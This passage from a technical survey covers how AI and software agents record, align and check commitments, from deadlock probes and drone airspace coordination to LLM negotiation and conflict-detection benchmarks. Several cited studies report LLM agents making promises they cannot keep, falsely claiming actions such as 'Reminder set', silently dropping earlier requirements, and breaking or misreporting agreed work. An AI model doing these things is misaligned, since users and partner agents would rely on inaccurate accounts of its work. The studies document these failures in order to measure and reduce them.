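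Nobody is in the courier's position when agents wait for each other in a cycle, like the writer, the analyst and the lawyer.

An agent's record of its own promises can also be wrong, because other agents' messages determine which of those promises are active.

### When debtor and creditor disagree

Suppose a seller has made the offer C(seller, buyer, pay, ship). The buyer sends the payment, and the seller sends a cancellation before the payment arrives.

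| | Buyer's conclusion | Seller's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| After sending its own message | I have paid, so the seller must ship | I have withdrawn an offer that nobody had accepted |
| After receiving the other message | The seller has cancelled an active commitment, which is a violation | The payment came too late, so I owe no goods |

Both agents have the same two messages and apply the same rules, but they reach opposite conclusions because they saw the messages in different orders. The seller may now promise the item to someone else, and its own check will find no conflict.

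Chopra and Singh call two agents aligned if they draw compatible conclusions about what one owes the other. *Tosca* extends this idea to the whole life cycle of a commitment, with one requirement for each side:

- If the creditor concludes that a commitment exists, is active or is in violation, the debtor must conclude the same.
- If the debtor concludes that it has fulfilled a commitment, or that the commitment has expired, the creditor must conclude the same.

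Other differences are harmless. For example, a seller that has just sent a quote knows about its offer before the buyer does, but the buyer does not yet expect anything.

The seller and the buyer can reach the same conclusion by using a rule that gives the same answer whether they see the payment or the cancellation first. They could agree that a cancellation has no effect if the buyer paid before receiving it. The seller would be able to verify this with the counters that Venkatraman and Singh attach to messages, because those on the payment show whether the buyer had already seen the cancellation. The seller has to keep the item until the buyer acknowledges the cancellation, though.

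*Tosca* concentrates on another cause of misalignment, in which one agent never sees a message. In its main example, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money for the merchant. The payment activates the merchant's promise to ship within five units of time, but the merchant does not know this because it did not receive the payment. The customer can fix this by forwarding a notice of the payment to the merchant. Similarly, the escrow service has promised to transfer the money once the merchant keeps its promise, but the shipper sends the goods straight to the customer, so the shipper or the merchant has to notify the escrow service.

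A program can work out these notices. For each change in a commitment's state, it lists the messages that show the change and adds a forwarding message wherever one party would not see the original. *Tosca* includes a proof that the agents can then always reach alignment by sending more messages. The added messages cannot introduce a deadlock into a protocol that had none.

However, the proof shows only that alignment is possible. Agents are still free to forward nothing, and if a customer's agent forgets to forward the notice, the customer will wait for a parcel that the merchant does not know it owes. Deadlines can also cause disagreement. If the buyer pays just before a deadline and the payment arrives just after it, the buyer may count the promise as active while the seller counts it as expired. *Tosca* recommends time limits about ten times as long as the largest message delay or clock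 difference. This makes such cases rarer, but a message sent in the last second can still arrive late.

### Following a chain of waits

Two agents whose records agree may still be part of a cycle of waiting that neither can see. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) describes a way to find the cycle without assembling the whole wait-for graph in one place. A waiting agent sends a short message, called a probe, to each agent it is waiting for. The probe contains the names of the agent that started the search, the sender and the receiver.

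The writer is waiting for the analyst, the analyst for the lawyer, and the lawyer for the writer. If the writer starts a search, it proceeds like this:

| Step | Probe | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (writer, writer, analyst) | The analyst is waiting too, so it notes that the writer depends on it and sends a probe to the lawyer |
| 2 | (writer, analyst, lawyer) | The lawyer is also waiting, so it makes the same note and sends a probe to the writer |
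| 3 | (writer, lawyer, writer) | The writer finds its own name in first place and reports a deadlock |

If the lawyer had not been waiting, it would have discarded the probe, and the search would have ended without a report. No agent has to reveal what it promised or why it is waiting.

One search needs at most one probe for each pair of agents that communicate. If 10,000 agents each wait for at most two others, one search needs at most 20,000 probes. But if all of them start a search, the total can reach 200 million. Chandy and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent start a search only after it has waited for some time. A longer delay means fewer probes, because many waits end by themselves, but agents also detect deadlocks later.

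A second version of the method handles agents that need only one of several others to act. The agent that starts the search sends a query to everyone it is waiting for. A waiting agent passes the first query it receives to everyone it is waiting for, and replies once they have all replied. If the same search reaches it again, it replies immediately. An agent that isn't waiting does not reply, so the first agent is deadlocked if it gets replies to all its queries. If a free librarian can also supply the writer's figures, the librarian will not reply and the writer will not report a deadlock.

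### A deadlock that no longer exists

Chandy and colleagues prove that their methods find every deadlock and never report a false one. The proof assumes that a waiting agent keeps waiting until it gets what it asked for. Agents in a marketplace may give up or change their plans, and a delayed message can then lead to a false report:

1. The writer sends a probe to the analyst, which forwards it to the lawyer.
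2. The analyst stops waiting for the lawyer, because its owner lets it use public data that needs no clearance. It sends the figures to the writer, but the network delays them.
3. The lawyer is still waiting for the draft, so it forwards the probe to the writer.
4. The writer receives the probe and reports a deadlock.
5. The figures arrive, and the writer can continue.

At step 4 there was no deadlock, since the figures were already on their way. A false report does little harm if the writer only sends a reminder, but it could do serious harm if the writer cancels a commitment. The writer can wait briefly and send a second probe before canceling. If the deadlock is real, the second probe will also come back.

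In another method, by Obermarck, computers send each other whole chains of waits. Florida State University's *Lecture #9* lists false deadlocks among the method's problems, because the computers record their waits at different moments. The messages also get longer as the number of participants grows, whereas a probe always contains three names.

Probes work only if agents forward them. A crashed agent cannot do this, so another program has to notice the crash and respond for it. An agent also has to know exactly whom it is waiting for. This is easy for a database program, but an LLM agent would have to work it out from a conversation.

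### Searching for a joint plan by message

Probes can find a cycle of agents waiting on each other, but not a shortage. Suppose three companies share a loading bay with room for one truck a day, and each has promised a customer that a truck will leave on Monday or Tuesday. The companies can keep any two of these promises, but not all three. If nobody manages the bay's calendar, the companies' agents can treat the problem as distributed constraint satisfaction, in which each agent chooses the value of its own variable, here the day, and the agents exchange messages to look for a compatible combination.

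In a standard method called asynchronous backtracking, the agents have a fixed order of priority. Suppose the order is A, B, C:

1. A chooses Monday and tells B and C.
2. B chooses Tuesday and tells C.
3. C has no day left, so it tells B that Tuesday does not work if A has Monday.
4. B has no other day either, so it tells A that Monday does not work.
5. A switches to Tuesday, and the agents go through the same steps with the days exchanged.
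6. A learns that Tuesday does not work either, so no plan exists.

This takes ten messages if each arrives before the next agent acts. A central solver would need only three, one from each company. The method always finds a plan if there is one, but on harder problems the number of messages can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, 20 agents with two possible days each have about a million combinations. Exchanging one message per combination, at a tenth of a second each, would take more than 24 hours.

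The agents also reveal parts of their schedules as they search. A company that wants to keep its schedule secret may prefer to share it with one trusted operator rather than answer many questions from its competitors.

### How drone operators share the sky

Drone operators in the United States use a system that combines a central index with direct exchanges. *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that the system covers low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's view, where air traffic controllers do not provide services. Each operator uses a service supplier or acts as its own. The suppliers follow F3548-21, a standard from the organisation ASTM.

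A planned flight consists of volumes of airspace, each with a start and end time. Two plans conflict if their volumes overlap at the same time. The suppliers find such conflicts with the help of the Discovery and Synchronization Service, an index that divides the map into cells. According to Rios (2024), in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, a supplier can look up which flights concern a cell and how to contact the suppliers responsible for them. The suppliers exchange the detailed plans directly. Planning a flight takes five steps:

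1. The supplier looks up the cells and times that its flight would use.
2. The index returns the other flights there and their suppliers' addresses.
3. The supplier requests the detailed plans from those suppliers. Each plan has a version number that changes when the plan does.
4. It compares the plans with its own and changes its route or times if they overlap.
5. It submits an entry for its flight to the index, along with the version numbers of all the plans it had to consider.

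The last step stops two agents that check at the same time from both going ahead. If another supplier has added or changed a relevant plan in the meantime, a version number will be missing or out of date, and the index will reject the entry. In a test report from InterUSS, which maintains the software, the index rejected a flight that overlapped an existing one because a version number was missing, and its response listed the conflicting flight. The supplier can then request the new plan and try again.

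The version numbers show that a supplier has the current plans, but the supplier is still responsible for avoiding conflicts with them. The FAA therefore reviews each supplier's service, and suppliers must pass an automated test before the main review.

Several organisations can run copies of the index, and a supplier gets the same result from any of them. Rios says this made the index more robust and avoided having to pick one company to host it. The copies have to form a single synchronised group. Linking two separate groups can work, but mistakes are likely. Rios compares it to two prisoners playing chess by calling out moves from different cells, each with their own board.

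### How well the drone system works

The arrangement is in commercial use. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that the FAA accepted the first two suppliers, Zipline and Wing, in July 2024. By June 2025, twelve suppliers had signed the data-sharing agreement, and the approved suppliers had expanded to areas in five states.

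The best figures on its use come from a press release by the delivery company Flytrex, published by sUAS News as *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). It reports that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace near Dallas in January and February 2026 without an airspace conflict. At one of the two sites, a Wing facility is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. These figures suggest that competitors can coordinate thousands of flights without a human intermediary. But the count is Flytrex's own, and the release gives no figures for outages of the index or for drones that left their planned routes.

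A drone that strays from its plan can hit another even if their plans never overlapped. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, conclude that sharing plans is not enough to meet safety targets if flights stray too often. Suppliers then also have to monitor whether drones follow their plans. Checking AI agents' commitments for conflicts has the same limitation, because agents may not keep the commitments that were checked. The drone system also does not cover crewed aircraft, so every operator needs a separate way to avoid them.

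The rules are becoming more flexible as traffic grows. Suppliers had until March 2026 to support two priority levels, according to *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft Lamprecht wrote for the drone company DroneUp. A high-priority flight may overlap a low-priority one, even if the low-priority drone is already in the air. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* would add negotiation and fairness rules. Suppliers will then have to settle who moves as well as detect the overlap.

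### LLM agents that settle conflicts by negotiating

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, studied two LLM agents that control the same diesel generators and batteries in a simulated power grid. The cost agent proposed running the generators and discharging the batteries while grid electricity was expensive. The resilience agent proposed saving the fuel and charging the batteries. The conflict was easy to find because both agents proposed settings for the same devices. It was harder for them to agree on settings without revealing the formulas behind their objectives.

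The researchers compared three procedures, with 20 trials each. In the first, the agents negotiated directly. In the second, another LLM agent mediated. In the third, an ordinary program calculated a weighted average of the two proposals in each round and asked both agents to move towards it. An agent's weight was:

distance from its first proposal to the last average ÷ distance from its current proposal to the last average.

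For example, an agent that started four units from the last average and is now two units from it has a weight of 2. An agent that has not moved has a weight of 1. An agent that compromises therefore has more influence over the next average.

The table gives each agent's average success, where 1 is the best possible outcome for that agent and 0 is the worst.

| Procedure | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
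|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LLM mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Weighted average | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three procedures were better for both agents than splitting the difference. This was possible because the agents gave some devices more weight than others. In one negotiation, they agreed after five rounds to leave the generators off, as the resilience agent preferred, and to discharge the batteries a little, as the cost agent preferred.

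Direct negotiation produced the most efficient agreements, meaning neither agent could have done better without the other doing worse. But its results varied widely between trials, and individual agreements often favoured one side. The other two procedures gave more consistent results but wasted some of the possible gains.

The agents did not always agree. In one trial with the weighted average, the resilience agent became less and less flexible because it refused to switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. After ten rounds, the program imposed its last average. A grid operator can impose a result this way, but two independent companies would have to agree to such a rule in advance.

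The agents also disclosed more than the set-up suggests. In a sample message, the cost agent objected that a proposal would "significantly increase my costs", which reveals its aim, though not its formula. The experiment covers only two agents, one model and one hour of the day, so it does not show how the procedures would work in a large group.

### LLM agents that settle conflicts without negotiating

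*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested whether agents can resolve a conflict without discussing it. Two to six simulated robots had to reach different goals on a grid as quickly as possible. Each robot's LLM ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. If several robots wanted the same goal or were about to enter the same square, each independently named the robot that should have it. If they all named the same robot, the conflict was over. Otherwise they waited a step and tried once more, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

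Seven models produced 8,511 conflicts. The last two columns compare the average number of steps until every robot reached its goal with the result under a fixed rule that the lowest-numbered robot always wins.

| Model | Agreed on first attempt | Needed a random draw | Steps, models decide | Steps, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 13.78 | 14.06 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 13.74 | 14.37 |
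| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 15.37 | 18.13 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 14.77 | 16.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 14.26 | 15.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 17.07 | 18.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 17.36 | 18.26 |

The rates depend strongly on the model. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they chose at random, so Llama 3.1's 60.6% is only a little better than chance. The best possible assignment of goals would have averaged 13.17 steps, and both Gemma models came close.

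Robots that follow the fixed rule always agree and need no further calls to a model, an advantage that the table does not show. Letting the model decide saved only 2% of the steps for Gemma 4 12B and 15% for Qwen. Whether this is worth the extra calls depends on how serious the consequences of a bad assignment are.

Reasoning alike helped the robots because they only had to name the same winner. In the experiments with the dining philosophers, where agents needed to act differently from their neighbours, reasoning alike often led agents running on the same model to deadlock.

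The set-up was also unusually favourable, because all robots in a trial ran on the same model, knew this, shared one goal, and saw the same distances and payoffs. Agents of competing companies would differ in all these respects. The random draw in Sinishaw and colleagues' procedure is still a useful example for them, because it guarantees that every conflict ends after at most two attempts.

### Comparing the arrangements

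The table compares a central registry with the alternatives. In every case, the agents also need the right domain knowledge and enough time for the computation.

| Arrangement | What it can detect | Delay | What others learn | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | any conflict among recorded promises | one exchange with the registry | the operator sees every promise | agents cannot record new promises until the registry recovers |
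| Each agent alone | conflicts among its own promises | no messages | nothing | other agents can continue |
| Agents exchanging messages | cycles of waiting and shortages | one message per agent in a cycle, but possibly exponentially many for a shortage | who is waiting for whom, or parts of schedules | searches that involve the failed agent may not finish |
| Shared index with direct exchanges | overlapping claims on resources that the index lists | one lookup and an exchange with each agent found, repeated if a plan changes | agents with nearby claims see the details | another copy of the index can take over, but a failed agent's details may be missing |

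An index seems the best choice for promises about specific resources at specific times, such as hotel rooms or a courier's time. Each entry would need only the resource, the period and a contact address. The three hotels that supplied rooms to the airline would never see each other's deals, because no two of them promised the same rooms. A trade secret could still leak if the entries show who is doing business with whom.

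Drone operators have an easier problem than most agents because all their conflicts are overlaps in space and time. An index of resources would not show that a seller and a buyer are each waiting for the other to go first. Agents would also need probes, which add little enough overhead to run alongside an index.

Either method works only for agents that take part. Drone operators have a strong reason to take part, because using an approved service counts in their favor when they apply to the FAA for permission to fly beyond the pilot's view. An open marketplace would need a similar incentive, since one agent that fails to list its claims or to forward probes can hide a conflict from all the others.

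## Turning what agents say into commitments that can be checked

To compare promises, a registry, an index or an agent's own filter needs a record of who owes what to whom, under which condition and by when. Formal methods assume this information is already available. LLM agents state it in ordinary sentences, so a program first has to extract it, and an extraction error can hide a real conflict or create a false one.

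### One promise with eight readings

Suppose an LLM agent writes to a client on Monday, "I'll get the report over once the data is in." The report takes a full working day to write. The data comes in two batches, sales figures on Tuesday evening and costs on Thursday evening. The agent has also promised a colleague to work on an audit all day Wednesday.

The sentence is ambiguous in at least three ways. "The data" could mean the first batch or both. The client could expect the report by the end of the next working day or at no particular time. "I" could mean this agent or its company, in which case another agent might write the report. With two readings each, there are eight combinations, and the table lists four of them.

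| "The data" | Deadline | Who writes the report | Conflict with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales figures | Wednesday evening | this agent | yes, because the report needs all of Wednesday |
| sales figures | Wednesday evening | another agent | no |
| sales figures | none | this agent | no, it can write the report on Thursday |
| both batches | Friday evening | this agent | no, it can write the report on Friday |

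The other four combinations don't conflict with the audit either. So whether a program that settles on one reading reports a conflict depends on a guess. If it always picks the most lenient reading, it will miss conflicts and record many promises without a deadline, which nobody can ever show to be broken. If it always picks the strictest, it will raise false alarms.

Which ambiguity matters depends on the other promise. If the agent had instead promised a lawyer that the company would send out no sales figures before Friday, the first two rows would both conflict with that promise, and it would make no difference who writes the report.

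A program could keep all eight readings, compare each with the agent's other promises, and ask a question only if the results differ. Here the program could ask whether the agent has to write the report itself by Wednesday evening. The agent should also tell the client the answer, or the two may still disagree about what the agent has committed to do.

This works only if the program notices the ambiguity. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can find faults in single engineering requirements, such as unclear or incomplete wording. Experts had marked the faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. In 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of these faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the entries that the experts considered sound. Individual runs found between about 13% and 50% of the faults, so a single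 run is unreliable. The test set is small and covers many kinds of faults besides ambiguity, but the results suggest that designers should not rely on a model to notice every vague promise.

### Extracting the parts of a commitment

Before LLMs, programs extracted commitments with grammar rules. *A Web-Based Tool for Analysing Normative Documents in English* (2017) describes a program that parses each sentence and looks for the agent, the action, any conditions, and whether the sentence expresses an obligation, permission or prohibition. In one example, students whose assignment is rejected have until day 25 to submit it again. The program found the student and the condition, but it recorded the action as "have until" instead of resubmitting the assignment.

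LLMs handle such sentences more flexibly. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 150 clauses from commercial contracts and asked it to identify the type of norm, the two parties, the antecedent and the consequent. The model often succeeded without any training examples, but it made recurring mistakes. It sometimes turned "may" into a duty, and it swapped the two parties until the prompt explained who is bound to whom in each type of norm. It also missed details, left fields empty and misread clauses joined by "and" or "or".

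The model is now several generations old, but any of these mistakes would still change the result of a conflict check. For example, a courier that promises delivery on Monday or Tuesday can choose the day, while one that promises deliveries on Monday and Tuesday needs a free van on both.

*LegalHalluLens* (2026) lists questions for challenging an extraction. Did it keep the exact "must" or "may"? Did it include every precondition and every exception after "unless"? Does the number come from this contract, or did the model fill in a value typical of such contracts? Is the unit right? For example, counting from 1 February in a non-leap year, thirty days end on 3 March but one month ends on 1 March, and that difference can determine whether two rentals overlap.

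### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

Some promises fail even though they conflict with no other promise. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it may say "I'll remind you tomorrow." In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment. The agent promises that something will happen after its turn ends, but its set-up gives it no way to make that happen. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user.

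A commitment can be empty for three reasons:

- **Capability.** The agent has no tool for the action, for example if it promises an email but cannot send one.
- **Time.** The action is due when the agent will not be running, and it has no way to schedule it.
- **Another party.** A person has to act, for example by calling the customer back, and the agent has no way to assign the task to anyone.

Whether a promise is empty depends only on the agent's set-up when it speaks, so a program can check it immediately. Tang and colleagues' checker works in four steps:

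1. An LLM extracts each promise from the reply, along with who is to act, what will trigger the action, any time expression, and the abilities it requires. It does not know which tools the agent has, so this knowledge cannot influence what it counts as a promise.
2. Fixed rules compare the required abilities with the agent's set-up. For example, a reminder needs a scheduler. An LLM decides only the cases that the rules don't cover or where the extraction was uncertain.
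3. If the promise is feasible, the program checks whether the agent called a suitable tool in the same turn.
4. An LLM answers five yes-or-no questions about the whole reply, such as whether it declines the request or claims to have done something that no tool did. Ordinary code then combines the results into one label.

A reply fails if it contains an empty commitment, a false claim such as "Reminder set", or a feasible promise without the tool call it needs.

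### How often models make empty promises

Tang and colleagues tested the models on 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later delivery or remembering something. They adapted 140 of these from voice commands and customer-support messages and wrote the other 153 from templates. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in five set-ups. The table gives their combined failure rates when the prompt included nothing about what the agent could do between turns.

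| Set-up | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass tasks to staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% made a false claim. The four models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools, mostly explaining that it could not do what the user asked. But it was also the LLM in the checker, so it was grading its own replies.

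These rates vary considerably with the type of request. Without tools, the open models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of the voice commands and 12.0% of the support messages. These figures include replies in which the models played a support agent. Most of the template requests asked the model to deliver something later or remember something, which are the requests that most often lead models to make promises.

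To validate the checker, two people labelled a sample of 300 replies from the open models. They almost always agreed on the 100 replies they both labelled, and the checker's labels matched theirs in 77% of cases. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but only 69% of the replies it counted as failures were failures according to them. Even if all the rest were false alarms, the failure rate without tools would still be at least 31.5%.

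### Three fixes and what they cost

Tang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce these failures. The first adds a few facts to the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user writes. The second adds instructions to either call the right tool now or say no. The third runs the checker on every reply and has the model rewrite the ones that fail. The table shows the changes for the open models in percentage points.

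| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts adds almost no overhead, but it helps only when the agent has no suitable tool. The instructions remove most failures in the set-up without tools, but when the models have a scheduler, they start refusing to set reminders that they could have set. Checking and rewriting works best, although the models had to rewrite 29% of their replies. The rewrite never adds a missing tool call, so the user gets an honest answer but still no reminder. The same checker also chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results, so the score for this fix leaves out any failures the checker missed.

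The checker doesn't detect conflicts between promises because it checks them one at a time. If an agent could book the workshop's only bench, the checker would accept each of the three repairs even though they conflict. It also doesn't compare the tool call with the promise, so a reminder set for 9 p.m. would count as support for a promise to remind someone at 9 a.m. But the extraction step already produces much of what a registry needs, including who acts, when and under what trigger. A registry would also need the resource and the amount.

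### Asking a model whether two statements conflict

A designer could skip the extraction and ask an LLM whether two promises conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar ability with 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as writing an email. The researchers added a requirement that contradicted an existing one, for example at least ten sentences when the email had to contain exactly five. The models then had to say whether each instruction contained a conflict, which was true of about half.

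The F1 score combines the share of conflicts that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that reported a conflict every time would score about 67% on such a balanced test, which is what Gemini 1.5 Flash scored. The published scores imply that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged 26 of the 100 instructions that had no conflict, and DeepSeek-R1 eight.

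Models also rarely mention a conflict unless someone asks. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o carried it out without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about the conflict in 45% of cases, the highest rate among the models tested. When a model did not mention the conflict, it tended to follow whichever requirement came later. An agent that treats its promises this way would break the earlier one without telling anyone.

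He and colleagues then told four models to look for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o now questioned 96% of instructions with one conflict, but also 40% of those without any. The other three models had false alarm rates of 22% to 53%. Newer models probably do better, but designers should measure false alarms as well as the share of conflicts found.

Long documents are harder to check. For *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues planted errors such as contradictory clauses in more than 7,500 contracts. On one of their two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected over 90% of the altered contracts, but only about half of the contracts it flagged had been altered. Its overall accuracy was about 48%, so it must have flagged nearly every contract. The study tested only older and smaller models.

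Recent models are better at recognising that two statements are unrelated than at identifying how they are related. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (Darif, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given no examples, had an F1 score of 87% for unrelated pairs of software requirements. For pairs with a specific relationship, such as one requirement needing another, its score was 29%. A system that shows the model similar pairs already labelled by people reached 93% for unrelated pairs. LLMs may therefore be more useful for discarding irrelevant pairs than for making the final decision on the rest.

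### Messages that state the commitment

Designers can avoid much of the extraction by having agents state their commitments in a fixed format. The commitment language in *Tosca* expresses the seller's duty to ship as `discharge ship[,pay + 5]`, which unambiguously means that shipping is due within five time units after payment. An order number links the payment to the right quote and shipment, so programs don't have to infer which order a word like "it" refers to.

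*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) applies this idea to LLM agents that diagnose faulty machines. The agents share a knowledge graph, which is a database of parts, faults, repairs and the links between them. To get the repair procedure for a bearing, an agent sends a command that starts at part B-4521 and follows the links named "addressed_by", rather than asking in ordinary language. Each of the seven message types is defined in terms of commitments. For example, a request commits the receiver to running the command and returning the result or an error.

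In 500 simulated cases, agents using these messages answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 67% for agents using free text and 74% for agents using JSON, a common data format. So a fixed format alone explains only part of the gain. The exact references to parts and faults also matter, since accuracy fell to 82% without them. The messages were 73% shorter than free text. In 21 real maintenance cases, agents using them found the right diagnosis in 18, compared with 11 for free text.

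These gains come with a loss of flexibility, because agents can't refer to anything outside the graph. Of the three real cases they got wrong, one involved a custom part missing from the graph, another a failure nobody had seen before, and the third an "intermittent noise" too vague to match with an entry. Building the graph also takes 200 to 500 hours if the field doesn't already have one. An LLM still has to translate what users write into commands, so extraction remains necessary wherever people are involved.

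G2CP's commitments would also need to change before competing companies could use them. A request binds the receiver immediately, which contradicts the principle that no agent can commit another. This is acceptable when one company designs all the agents, but in a marketplace a request should become binding only after the receiver accepts it, as in the system by Nguyen and colleagues. Ben Khaled and Monticolo also did not test whether the format helps detect conflicting commitments.

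A promise can also lose some of its meaning when it is put into a fixed format. "I should be able to send it on Friday, unless the supplier is late again" is useful to a client, but a form with a single deadline turns it into either a firm promise or no promise. One compromise is for the sending agent to fill in a form and send it with the sentence. That agent knows best what it meant, and the form makes it choose a deadline. However, the two may not match, and a human client will rely on the sentence, so a program should compare them before sending the message.

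### False alarms among 50 million pairs

Even a very accurate test produces many false alarms if it has to check enough pairs. The marketplace with 10,000 commitments has about 50 million pairs. If a checker is wrong about one harmless pair in a thousand, it raises about 50,000 false alarms. If 100 pairs really conflict and the checker finds 95 of them, only about one alarm in 500 is correct, and people would soon stop reading the alarms.

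Tang and colleagues saw the same effect. In the sample that people labelled, the checker found a promise or a false claim in half the replies, and most of the failures it reported were real. The researchers then sampled about 49,000 replies from old chat logs, where people rarely ask for anything to happen later. They ran the checker on the 6,569 replies with promise-like wording and on a random 1,994 of the rest. When people reviewed 49 promises that the checker had flagged as empty, they confirmed only seven. Most of the others were part of a story or an email that the user had asked for, or described what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply.

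Conflicts are rare in real collections too. *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (Patil, Kumari and colleagues, 2026) used one set of safety requirements with 10 conflicting pairs and 6,776 harmless ones. A model that wrongly flagged 8% of harmless pairs, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the test with instructions, would raise about 540 false alarms on this set and find at most 10 conflicts.

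The best remedy is to check fewer pairs. Two commitments can compete for a resource only if they need the same one at the same time. For the table, suppose the 10,000 commitments are spread evenly over 1,000 resources and 30 days, and each takes one day. Suppose also that all 100 real conflicts are over resources and that the checker again finds 95 of them.

| Pairs to check | Number | False alarms if 0.1% of harmless pairs are flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms if 8% are flagged | Correct alarms |
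|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 million | 50,000 | 0.2% | 4 million | 0.002% |
| Same resource | 45,000 | 45 | 68% | 3,600 | 3% |
| Same resource and day | 1,500 | 1 or 2 | 99% | 112 | 46% |

The higher error rate may be more realistic for the last row. Most pairs that the filter removes are obviously harmless, such as a car rental and a medical appointment. The remaining pairs resemble real conflicts, so the checker will probably misjudge them more often.

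Patil and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on five sets of requirements. For each requirement, it kept a short list of others that had similar wording or mentioned the same actors, actions or objects. The lists included 94% to 100% of the true conflicts and cut the number of pairs to check by about half. But a filter based on shared words can miss indirect conflicts, such as the one between evacuating workers and not flying helicopters, and deadlocks still need a separate search.

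Once a program has the resource, amount and time of each promise, it can often compare the promises with just an ordinary calendar check. The LLM then has to read each promise only once. At one second per call, reading 10,000 promises takes less than three hours, while asking the LLM about all 50 million pairs of them would take 19 months.

Extraction errors now matter more, because the program must read both promises correctly to detect a conflict. If it gets the resource or the time wrong in 5% of promises, it reads both correctly in only about 90% of conflicting pairs and can miss the rest. Overlooking promises is worse. Tang and colleagues' extraction step found a promise in only 69% of the replies where people found one. If each promise had an independent 69% chance of being found, the step would record both sides of only 48% of conflicts.

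A program that is unsure of a date can record a longer period. If every promise in the example covered three days instead of one, two promises for the same resource would overlap about five times as often. That would raise the number of pairs to check from 1,500 to about 7,500 and, at the lower error rate, the number of false alarms from one or two to about seven.

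## Whether agents do what they committed to

Every early check relies on agents doing what their recorded commitments describe. Suppose a workshop's agent accepts a repair for Thursday because the bench is free that day. If the agent finishes Wednesday's repair late, the bench is still occupied on Thursday and the customer has to wait, even though the two commitments never conflicted. Early checks are therefore more useful when agents reliably keep their commitments.

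### Two agents changing the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is the main test of whether agents do what they committed to. It gave pairs of LLM agents 652 programming tasks in 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent had to add one feature. The two features were compatible, but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time, but neither could see the other's copy. A program then merged the copies, and the pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

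| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

With the two leading models, pairs solved only a little over half as many tasks as a single agent.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. With GPT-5, the code passed the tests after a standard merge in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After other programs repaired the simple merge conflicts, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages.

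Khatua and colleagues attribute this to the agents often agreeing on which lines each would edit, but not on what the code should do. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages about adding options to the same function. One agent reported that an option was on by default when it should have been off, and neither noticed the mistake. A registry that recorded only which lines each agent would change could not have revealed this problem.

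### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it had not.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised, or the agents had no agreement that they could check.
- **Poor communication (26%).** For example, an agent did not answer a question that its partner needed answered.

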